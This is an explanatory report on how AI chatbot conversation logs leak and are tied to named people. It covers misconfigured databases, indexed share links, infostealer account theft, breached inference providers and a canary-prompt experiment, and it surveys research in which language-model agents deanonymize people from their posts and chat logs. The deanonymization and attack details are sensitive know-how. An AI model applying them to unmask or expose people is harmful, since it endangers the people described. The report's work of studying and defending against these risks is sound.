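# Leaks of personal-advice conversations held by AI providers: harms and safeguards

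## What AI providers hold when people ask for personal advice

People ask AI chatbots about illness, failing marriages, debts, crimes and suicidal thoughts. The companies behind the best-known chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot) usually keep a copy of what users type. A user's *conversation log* is that copy plus the account details, times and attached files that go with it. Logs can leak when a company exposes them by mistake, intruders steal them, or a court orders the company to hand them over. Someone who wishes the user harm may then have material for blackmail or worse. The best-documented harms of this kind come from stolen psychotherapy and medical records, so it matters what a chat log contains and how closely it resembles a therapist's file.

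### What is in a log

Under the 18 May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company collects an account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, login credentials, payment information and purchase history. It also collects prompts and any files, images, audio or video the user uploads. The user's browser or device sends an IP address, the date and time of each request, device identifiers and a rough location, or a precise one if the user allows it. If a user connects their phone's address book, OpenAI also receives details of people who have never used ChatGPT. A newer version of the policy took effect on 10 September 2026. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *OpenAI privacy policy*, it adds advertising history and interests for people on the Free and Go plans.

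The log also includes the chatbot's answers. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists both "Inputs" and "Outputs" among the data the company collects, and notes that personal details in a prompt may reappear in the reply. When a user describes a violent partner, the reply will often restate the situation more clearly than the user did.

ChatGPT can also save *memories*, details about the user that carry over from one chat to the next. These have mattered more since July 2026, when OpenAI began letting US users connect hospital records and Apple Health data to their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the connected records do not directly produce memories, but conversations about them can. If the user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything from it already in a conversation stays until the user deletes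 that conversation. One diagnosis can therefore be in the synced record, a chat and a memory, and the user has to delete each separately. Finding the right chat may be hard because, among early testers, more than 70% of health-related conversations happened outside the area OpenAI had built for them.

Logs also grow faster the longer someone uses a chatbot. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, in a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, daily messages were 50% higher six months after sign-up than at the start.

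### Who holds which part

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, the model's developer is also the app maker and holds all of the above. Its suppliers hold some of it too. OpenAI, for example, discloses personal data to hosting and cloud firms, customer-service and analytics vendors, payment processors, and companies that check age or identity. These firms do not all need the same data. A hosting firm may store the full text of a chat, but a payment processor has no obvious use for it.

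Some people seek advice through an app that another company has built on the model, such as a companion app or a wellness coach. This company, the *intermediary*, typically runs the accounts, takes the payments and can keep its own copy of the conversation, while the developer receives the text in order to answer it. OpenAI covers these conversations in its contract with the business customer, not in its consumer policy. Anthropic likewise treats the business customer as the "controller", the party in charge of the data, and itself as a processor with its own suppliers. Users of these apps therefore can't rely on the developer's privacy policy alone to learn how their conversations are handled.

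Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may open its users' content, so if an employee uses the account to ask about a drinking problem, their employer can find the question.

### How many people ask for personal advice

Published figures seem to conflict because studies count different things. In 2025 OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied 1.58 million messages, which they drew at random from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Only 1.9% concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflection, a use that OpenAI's researchers called "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. But the 1.9% does not cover all personal advice, because the researchers counted health advice under "practical guidance", along with tutoring and how-to questions. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* puts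 that category at 29% of conversations.

OpenAI has since counted health separately. In January 2026, it said health care made up more than 5% of all messages, with over 40 million people asking about it each day, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* put the weekly figure at 200 million of 800 million users. By July, OpenAI's weekly figure was more than 300 million. These totals cover intimate questions but also mundane ones, such as the well over a million a week about health insurance.

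OpenAI's running dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), extends to September 2026 and sorts messages by purpose as well as topic. "Asking" means seeking information, "doing" means wanting a piece of work produced, and "expressing" means voicing views or feelings without wanting anything back. A question about whether to leave a husband would count as asking, as would a question about the boiling point of water.

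Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a definition closer to the subject of this report. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier then selected the roughly 6% in which people asked what they should do in their own personal lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. Of the selected conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The classifier may have mislabeled some conversations, and Claude's users are not representative of the public. Some users told Claude they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

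Surveys count people instead of messages, and they give higher percentages. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for health. Among all adults, 18% said one reason was to get health information they felt uncomfortable talking about. A few months earlier, a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% had used chatbots for health in the past year and 16% had asked about mental health. The mental-health figure was 28% among adults under 30 and 30% among the uninsured. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports on a narrower use, emotional support, and puts it at one in ten US adults and one in five of those under 30.

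KFF also found that 13% of all adults had given an AI tool personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes. Of these people, 65% were worried about the privacy of what they had uploaded.

The most serious conversations involve people in crisis. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations containing signs of suicidal planning. In *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US*, Bauschard estimates that this is about a million people a week, based on 700 million users. OpenAI could only calculate this rate by analysing the conversations.

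### Private details in real conversations

Topic counts do not show what people disclose in passing. The largest study of these disclosures is *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, published in the 2026 *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. In August 2025 they collected conversations for which users had created public links and which search engines had indexed or web archives had saved. They analysed 100,342 of them: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Copilot.

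The researchers kept the users' messages and discarded the chatbots' replies. A pattern-matching program first searched for items with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced each with a coded placeholder. A language model running on the researchers' own machine then searched for details without a fixed format, such as a diagnosis or an employer, and assigned each finding one of 44 codes. It also scored each finding for sensitivity, for how directly it identified someone, and for whether the user had disclosed the actual value. On that last scale, a user who typed their own social security number would score at the top, while one who only asked how the numbers work would score low.

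The model found private data in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. The rate was about 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot, so the overall rate mostly reflects ChatGPT. Of the 9,623 separate issues, 76% were rated low-risk and 23% high or critical. Of the issues that fell into a single category, 39% involved location, 25% involved profile details such as names, jobs and family, and under 4% involved health. The 327 health issues amount to about one for every 300 conversations in the whole sample.

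Three privacy experts checked 200 conversations by hand and found private data in 100. The model had detected private data in 69 of those and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. It flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did and missed many employers and job titles, so location's first place in the ranking is uncertain.

Long conversations contained more private data. Of the 2,036 conversations that the researchers had to split up because of their length, 20% contained private data, and 60% of the instances found in these were in the last quarter of the user's messages. Users may relax as a conversation goes on, but Mollaeefar and colleagues concede that a complicated problem may equally well require users to give specifics late in the conversation.

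They regard 8% as a minimum because people choose which conversations to share. That is plausible for intimate matters, but a study of shared chats cannot test it. The gaps in the analysis are a stronger reason to think the figure is low. The automated analysis skipped uploaded files, although the manual check found CVs and medical prescriptions among them. It also skipped the chatbot's replies, some of which included details from earlier conversations. The coding scheme has no category for religion, political opinion or sexual orientation. Someone who confessed to an affair without naming anybody would probably not have been counted.

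### A chat log and a therapist's notes

| | Therapist's notes | Conversation log |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Usually a summary in the therapist's words | The user's own words and the chatbot's replies, with times |
| Holder | A therapist, clinic or health service, and its software suppliers | A technology company and its suppliers, sometimes an app maker or employer too |
| Other people in it | Partners, relatives and colleagues, as far as the therapist writes them down | The same people, plus whatever the user pastes in, such as their messages or photographs |
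| Duties | Professional confidentiality and, in many countries, health-privacy law | Mainly the company's terms and general privacy law |

ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned users not to treat ChatGPT as a therapist, because the law does not protect those conversations the way it protects conversations with a therapist. The people a user describes are in an even worse position, because they did not agree to any terms and may not know that the log exists.

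In some respects, a therapist's file is more dangerous than a chat log. The clinic normally knows the patient's identity, nearly every page is sensitive, and a professional made the diagnosis. A chat log is mostly recipes, homework and office emails, and the user may be inventing a story or asking for a friend. A thief would have to search for the damaging parts, which used to give users some protection but now gives them little. Mollaeefar and colleagues sifted their 100,000 conversations in about nine days of computing on a single graphics card. Once found, a damaging passage is harder to disown than a therapist's paraphrase because it is in the user's own words.

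### From a stored record to a harmed person

Four things have to happen before a log harms the person who wrote it. A company keeps the record, the record escapes, someone ties it to a person, and someone uses it against that person. In terms of probability:

P(harm) = P(kept) × P(escapes, if kept) × P(tied to a person, if escaped) × P(used against them, if tied)

As an invented example, suppose companies keep 90% of logs, 2% of those leak, readers can identify the writers of half the leaked logs, and someone exploits 1% of the identified ones. The product is 0.00009, or nine people in 100,000. Halving any factor halves the result, and reducing any factor to zero makes it zero. A safeguard should therefore be judged by which factor it reduces and by how much. Deleting logs promptly reduces the first factor. Removing names reduces the third, but achieves little if the text itself identifies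 the writer. The formula describes one person's risk and doesn't show how many people could be harmed together, because a single theft can release millions of logs at once.

Records can leak in ways that call for different defences. *Exposure* means that outsiders could read the data, whether or not anyone is known to have done so, as with the publicly shared chats in *Chatbot Confessions*. A *breach* means that someone gained unauthorised access to the data. *Compelled disclosure* means that a court order, warrant or subpoena required the company to hand over records, and it did. OpenAI reserves the right to share user data with authorities when the law requires it, or when OpenAI believes in good faith that it does. Better defences against intruders don't prevent these disclosures. The third link is also often complete before the company hands over the record, since an investigator may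 begin with a named suspect and ask for that person's chats.

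## How private conversations get out

Conversation logs have leaked from app makers' databases, from infected computers, from suppliers that run AI models for other companies, and through links that users created themselves. When researchers find an open database, they usually can't tell whether someone else found it first. The evidence of theft from suppliers is firmer, because in November 2026 the workspace app Notion and the model-hosting companies NEAR AI and Together AI each disclosed that intruders had taken customers' text.

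### Databases left open

A chatbot app has to store conversations so users can return to them later. Small app makers usually rent this storage from a large cloud company but set their own rules for who can read it. A mistake in those rules can let anyone who finds the storage read the conversations without a password.

Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that claims more than 50 million users, exposed private chats by misconfiguring Firebase, Google's platform for building mobile apps. In January 2026 an independent security researcher who goes by Harry had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and in this app an authenticated user could reach the storage where the chats were. This authentication shows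 only that a visitor has an account, and the app apparently didn't also check that the account owned the files it was requesting.

Each user's file contained their complete chat history with timestamps, the name they had given the chatbot, their settings and the model they had used. Some people had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or for help writing a suicide note, and others had asked how to make methamphetamine. Users averaged about 12 messages each, so many had probably tried the app briefly and left. Regular users had far more to lose, because the database kept everything they had written.

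Chat & Ask AI is an intermediary for models from larger companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies could not have prevented this leak by securing their own servers better.

Harry extracted a million messages from 60,000 Chat & Ask AI users to analyse them. This shows that an outsider could copy the data, but not whether anyone with worse intentions had done so before him. Two AI companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had already left users' conversations on an unprotected server in 2025.

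302.ai is another intermediary, which customers use to reach models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. In October 2026 researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could open a storage area that 302.ai kept on Microsoft's cloud. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). The logs recorded users' prompts, the replies, the model, times and cost. Some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. Another 26,000 or so compressed archives held conversation summaries, prompts, replies and users' attached files.

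Several of the logs came from a well-known sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. Customers thought they were writing to the manufacturer. Most would have had no reason to know that 302.ai existed, so they could not have checked its privacy policy or asked it to delete anything.

The data went offline after the researchers contacted the company. Cybernews could not establish how it had become public, though an accident seemed likely, and found no evidence that criminals had downloaded it. That is fairly weak reassurance, because outside researchers can see that files are open but would need the company's access records, if it kept any, to learn who had copied them. Some coverage, such as Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026), called the incident a breach, but Cybernews had shown only an exposure.

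### Links that search engines found

When a user presses the share button in Claude, the software puts a snapshot of the conversation on a web page with its own address. ChatGPT and most other chatbots work in much the same way. People typically use the button to show a conversation to one person or a small group, but anyone who has the address can open the page. Although nobody could realistically guess the address, a search engine may find it, for example in a public forum post, and add the page to its results.

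In July 2026, members of a Reddit forum about Claude discovered a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations on Google. Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that the conversations ranged from erotica to programming and work notes. Some reportedly included names and addresses, or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Someone who finds a wallet key can usually spend the money, so this type of leak can cause the owner a loss even without blackmail. Nolan mentions no thefts.

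Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines a directory of shared chats and that nobody can discover a link unless the user has shared it. It added that sharing a conversation makes it publicly accessible, and that third parties may archive it like other web content. This describes the technology reasonably well but doesn't answer the complaint that many users thought they were showing a chat to a friend when they were in effect publishing it.

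By the time of Nolan's report, the search phrase no longer brought up the Claude chats, but many of the pages were still live, so anyone who had saved an address could read them. The leak covered only conversations that people had shared, since a shared link does not give access to the rest of the user's account.

In 2025, Google listed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations in its search results. Claude and xAI's Grok have had similar problems. OpenAI responded that year by removing an option that let users make a shared chat discoverable by search engines. This stopped people from choosing the option by mistake, but it could not remove copies that others had already made, such as the archived pages that Mollaeefar and colleagues used in *Chatbot Confessions*.

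A flaw that OpenAI fixed in October 2026 put people who opened shared links at risk. Researchers at Parameter Labs found that an attacker could hide code in a shared ChatGPT conversation, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). If a logged-in user opened the link, the website would run the code as though it came from that user. An ordinary shared link reveals only one conversation, but this code could have copied all of the user's private chats to another server or taken over the account.

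Parameter Labs reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI confirmed it three days later, raised its severity to critical, and finished fixing it on 26 October. The researchers had used only their own test accounts, so their work harmed no ordinary users. Their tests could not show whether an attacker had found the flaw earlier.

### Stolen accounts

A thief can get private conversations by logging in as the user, without finding a fault in the chatbot. *Infostealers* are malicious programs that collect passwords and other secrets from an infected computer. They also take session tokens, which a browser stores so that the user does not have to log in on every visit. With a working token, a thief can sometimes enter the account without a password or a second login check. Changing the password does not always end the stolen session.

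Criminals trade infostealer data in large files, and security companies search those files for victims. In September 2026 the security company SOCRadar published an analysis of more than a million infostealer records connected with AI services. The records involved over 80,000 corporate web domains, according to *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* (Antipov, 2026). SOCRadar then examined 482 large companies more closely and found 5,434 records tied to about 1,500 work email addresses. Of those companies, 295 had appeared in the stolen data within the previous 90 days.

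Logins or sessions for ChatGPT and other OpenAI services turned up at 358 of the 482 companies, and OpenAI accounted for about 90% of the records. SOCRadar attributes this to ChatGPT's popularity and to employees who open accounts without telling their employer, and does not claim that ChatGPT is easier to break into.

A domain appears in the data because its employees' logins or sessions were stolen, and its owner's network may never have been hacked. A million records means fewer than a million victims, because each email address in the detailed sample had between three and four records on average. SOCRadar chose large companies for that sample, so it can't be used to estimate how common such thefts are among all users. Someone asking about a divorce may well use a personal account, which a count of work addresses would miss.

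The count also doesn't show that anyone read the chats. A stolen session can open the account's conversation history, but SOCRadar does not say that this happened in every case. The thieves may instead want to use the account at the owner's expense. In late August 2026, Anthropic responded to a wave of hijacked Claude accounts by cancelling the stolen sessions, removing the affected users' saved payment methods and refunding charges it judged unauthorised. It blamed ordinary infostealers on users' computers and said Claude itself had no flaw. Criminals also steal the keys that developers use to pay for models, and use or resell the access at the owner's expense.

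Account theft is especially dangerous for people who have asked for personal advice. It typically affects one person at a time, but the thief gets the conversations along with the login and usually the email address. If the user has connected the account to other services, such as email or cloud storage, the thief may be able to reach those too. SOCRadar recommends that companies treat any account that appears in infostealer data as a sign of an infected computer, since a new password helps little while the malware is still running.

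### The companies between the user and the model

Many apps send prompts through a *router* such as OpenRouter, rather than straight to a model's developer. The router gives its customers access to many models through one service, and forwards each request to an *inference provider*, a company that runs the model. Encryption protects a prompt as it travels from one company to the next, but each company decrypts it to process it or send it on. The user may know the name of only the first company.

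From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts in transit. The company's chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets, such as a web link, a password or a key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Each secret was used in only one prompt, sent to one provider. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded every login attempt. If someone tried a key, the researchers knew that the prompt had been read, and they could look up which provider, model and privacy setting it had gone through.

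Dragos mapped the companies along each route in two ways. It put a link to an image on its own server in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time. It also sent slightly faulty requests to trace the companies through their error messages, because each router wrapped its own message around the one from the next company in line. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

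#### Three compromised providers

Dragos found signs that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took about 200 AWS keys in late October. They got every request that Dragos sent to that provider during a few short periods.

The thieves tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials, and attempted to add users of their own so that they could come back. They made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. One key that Dragos planted on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later. In one case, someone used secrets from two of the providers together from a single rented server, so the same attacker had probably compromised both.

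The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time. Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos concluded the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too. This inference is strong for the largest breach, because the attackers took everything Dragos sent during the affected periods and had no obvious way to single out its prompts in advance.

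At two of the three providers, the attackers stole some requests that Dragos had marked for *zero data retention*, a setting under which the provider promises to store nothing once it has answered. The provider may have kept the text anyway, or the attackers may have copied it as it arrived. Dragos found evidence of live copying at the provider with the largest breach. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers were reading traffic where it entered the system. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

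#### Prompts read without a break-in

On an open marketplace for AI models, requests go to whichever reseller offers the lowest price. Dragos found that these resellers could read and keep prompts without hacking anything, by turning on logging. Some of the readers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to Dragos' servers by hand. Dragos also found that a router's operator was sending some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator said it had stopped.

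Dragos also found that between July and October, the systems of a Chinese AI lab it did not name opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked for zero data retention or no data collection. These automatic visits do not prove that a person read the prompts, and large US providers also returned to open links after requests.

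One case did involve people. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have got the rest from a stored record. KBY Technologies concludes that the record was a copy of the full prompt, but a saved list of links would have been enough. The evidence therefore shows that some data survived, but not how much.

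The Chinese developer MiniMax said in a notice on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and automatically visited some of them. The affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as zero-retention. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said it had turned off the feature on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign, in the requests it checked, that other content had reached third parties. Atlas Cloud, which resells several MiniMax models, nevertheless told its users to assume that any secret they had sent was exposed.

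OpenRouter responded to the research by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. It cut some of these only as a precaution, and it notified all customers who might have been affected. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. As of 1 December, the company had not named the three providers, which may not be the three that Dragos found to be compromised. Customers who receive no notice therefore have little way to check whether they were affected.

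#### How far the experiment applies to personal advice

Dragos tested services that developers use to build software. It did not examine anyone's ChatGPT or Claude history, and its prompts contained planted credentials rather than personal disclosures, so the results can't show how often personal conversations leak. The 200 keys from the largest breach came from about one in 10,000 of the prompts, but that rate doesn't apply to real users, because Dragos chose where to send its prompts and real users' requests will not follow the same pattern.

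The method also detects a theft only when somebody uses a planted secret, so it could miss a blackmailer who copies thousands of conversations about affairs but never uses an AWS key. The thieves Dragos did detect targeted credentials, which software can find and test automatically. This fits the motives behind many of the account thefts and suggests that intimate text has so far been a by-product for these criminals.

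Dragos recommends choosing the inference provider directly and avoiding reseller marketplaces. Fewer companies can then read a prompt, but the user still depends on the provider's security and data-sharing agreements.

### Thefts of customers' text from suppliers

Together AI announced on 21 November 2026 that an outsider had downloaded samples of customers' prompts. The company had collected the samples for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private online repository. Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository by mistake. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

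TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider tested secrets from the prompts, so they read at least some of what they took. As with the Dragos experiment, the known misuse involved credentials.

Notion users' conversations leaked through a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, which it discovered on 6 October, a financially motivated criminal group stole credentials and account and billing information (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The second began on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The attackers reached those machines the next day, then took internal data and customers' datasets.

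Notion learned about the theft in stages. On 2 November, Fireworks reported the theft of what turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and on 4 November deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks, but the thieves already had their copy. Fireworks warned on 6 November that the thieves might have real customer data and confirmed the final dataset two days later. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says the dataset included transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI assistant.

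Fireworks had promised Notion that it would not keep any data, but after the theft Notion wrote that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). A customer like Notion would find this hard to detect before a theft, because a provider returns the same answers whether or not it stores prompts.

The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most were unattributable (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). Notion used "unattributable" to mean that the files had no label showing who wrote a chat or which workspace it came from, but the text itself could still contain names. The percentage doesn't show how many people were affected, because a workspace may belong to one person or to a whole company. Notion advised affected customers to treat the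 data as exposed and to replace any passwords they had pasted into its assistant.

The copies stolen from Together AI and Notion's supplier were not needed to answer users. Together AI had saved its samples for testing. Notion had used the transcripts for Insights, a feature that categorized chats to show customers how they were using AI. A promise about how long the main record is kept protects users less if staff can copy parts of it for another purpose.

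The intruder who attacked NEAR AI got in through a flaw in SGLang, open-source software that the company used to run its models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data, including chat history, from 18 AI agents on an older system. On 8 November the intruder could also have watched live requests on one server, even those in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed stored conversations from its Private Chat product.

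### Two incidents at OpenAI

The Mixpanel incident of November 2025 and the TanStack incident of May 2026 both affected OpenAI, which said that no chats were taken in either.

Mixpanel supplied analytics for the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. An attacker broke into its systems and exported users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that no chats, passwords or payment details were lost. OpenAI at first described those affected as users of its developer service, then clarified in December that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had logged in to the developer site or submitted help requests. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned that criminals might use the details to write convincing fake emails. Because the data identified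 people as OpenAI users, a criminal could pose as the company when contacting them.

The TanStack incident came closer to OpenAI's own systems. Attackers put malicious code into a common open-source software library, and it infected two OpenAI employees' computers. The malware stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or misused the stolen credentials. An outside forensics company took part in the investigation.

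OpenAI was already introducing protections that would have blocked the malicious download, but the two computers did not have them yet. The affected repositories also contained signing certificates, which computers and phones use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. A criminal with a working certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine and collected conversations as people typed them. OpenAI found no sign of this. It replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

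## How a leaked conversation is tied to a named person

Someone who wants to blackmail or threaten the user behind a leaked conversation has to know who that user is. Account data stored with the text, or a name or address the user typed, may reveal this. Otherwise, a combination of ordinary details may fit only one person. Researchers use the term *re-identification* for working out who a record without a name is about.

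### Account data and typed-in names

A thief who hijacks a ChatGPT account can usually identify its owner, because the email address comes with the chats. Other collections identify users less reliably. Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs distinguish users by their logins and browser cookies, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Each record includes the user's country and state, a scrambled version of their IP address, and the language and browser details their device sent. These details may not distinguish two people in one household who have the same kind of phone, and they may make one person who chats at home and at work look like two users.

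Most of the transcripts stolen from Notion's supplier had no account label, so a thief would have to identify the users from the text, which is sometimes possible. In the shared chats that Mollaeefar and colleagues analysed, their software flagged addresses 3,429 times and names 1,492 times. The address count is probably too high, because the software over-reported locations, and some of the names belong to people other than the user. But when a name appears with a town or an employer, a reader may be able to identify the person with an ordinary web search.

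### Details that fit one person

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they live in a certain town of 80,000 people, work as a nurse, have epilepsy and are raising children alone.

| Detail | Share of people in the town | People who fit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | All | 80,000 |
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 100 | 800 |
| Has epilepsy | 1 in 100 | 8 |
| Is raising children alone | 1 in 8 | 1 |

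Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, meaning that nurses have epilepsy and raise children alone as often as everyone else does. In practice, such details are often correlated. If one in four of the town's nurses with epilepsy were single parents, two people would fit the description.

The final figure is also only an average. The writer fits all four details, and on average about one of the other 79,999 people does too, so the chance that nobody else fits is about 37%. A fifth detail that applies to one person in 20 would raise that chance to about 95%. A long conversation can therefore identify someone who never says anything especially unusual.

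In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, gender and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States (cited in Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Date of birth is so revealing because there are more than 29,000 possible birth dates for people under 80.

The nurse's former husband would recognise her at once from the details in her conversation. Although those details fit only her, a stranger would have to find another record that links them to her name, and that search used to take skill and time.

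### From AOL's search logs to language models

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches by more than 650,000 users for research. It had replaced usernames with numbers, but each user's searches all carried the same number, and many people had searched for their own name, their town or their relatives. Reporters at The New York Times traced one user, a woman in Georgia. AOL took the file down within days, but others had already copied it.

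Twenty years later, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of those search histories to an AI agent that could browse the web. They chose histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or niche interests, and excluded any in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public records. Because the histories were selected this way, the result does not give a rate for AOL users in general.

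In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues found that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their online posts with high accuracy. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but the models could do the work at a much lower cost.

Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this on chatbot logs in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age group, gender and country. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. This figure is based on messages in full private histories, so it is not comparable with the 8% in *Chatbot Confessions*, which is based on conversations that people chose to share.

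The researchers then removed messages in which users described themselves and asked a model to infer the three traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Country was probably the easiest because someone writing in Portuguese, for example, was likely to be Brazilian. The model relied heavily on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It misidentified half of the women as men and put no user aged 45 or over in the correct age group.

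### Experiments on naming people

Guessing that a writer is a young woman in Lagos is much easier than naming her. Experiments on naming people report *recall*, the share of people in the test whom the system names correctly, and *precision*, the share of its guesses that are right. A system that guesses only when its confidence is high will have high precision but may have low recall.

Lermen and colleagues ran the largest tests on real accounts. In one test, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts and removed names and links from the summary. An AI agent then tried to identify each person on the open web, which cost $1 to $4 per profile. In a separate test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

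Other tests used Anthropic's interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, which the company had published after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify scientists who had mentioned a publication, and Lermen and colleagues tried a slightly larger group. Neither had a record of who the interviewees were, so they checked the matches by hand. To get round this, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 imitation interviews from the public details of real people who had identified themselves on Reddit.

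Ko and colleagues ran the test closest to a leaked personal conversation, though it is also the smallest. They selected 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations from their own group's logs, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to an agent with web access. At most 12 people could have written the conversations.

| Test | Where the system searched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
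| Hacker News users (Lermen and colleagues) | Open web | 67% (226 of 338) | 90% |
| LinkedIn profiles matched to Hacker News accounts (Lermen and colleagues) | About 89,000 accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Interviews with scientists (Lermen and colleagues) | Open web | 9 of 33 | 82% (9 of 11 guesses) |
| Interviews with scientists (Li) | Open web | 6 of 24 | Not given |
| Imitation interviews (Wen and Li) | Open web | 47–48% for the five best set-ups | 89–97% for the six best, counting only confident guesses |
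| Masked ChatGPT conversations (Ko and colleagues) | Open web | One person, from a group of at most 12 | The one confirmed name was right |

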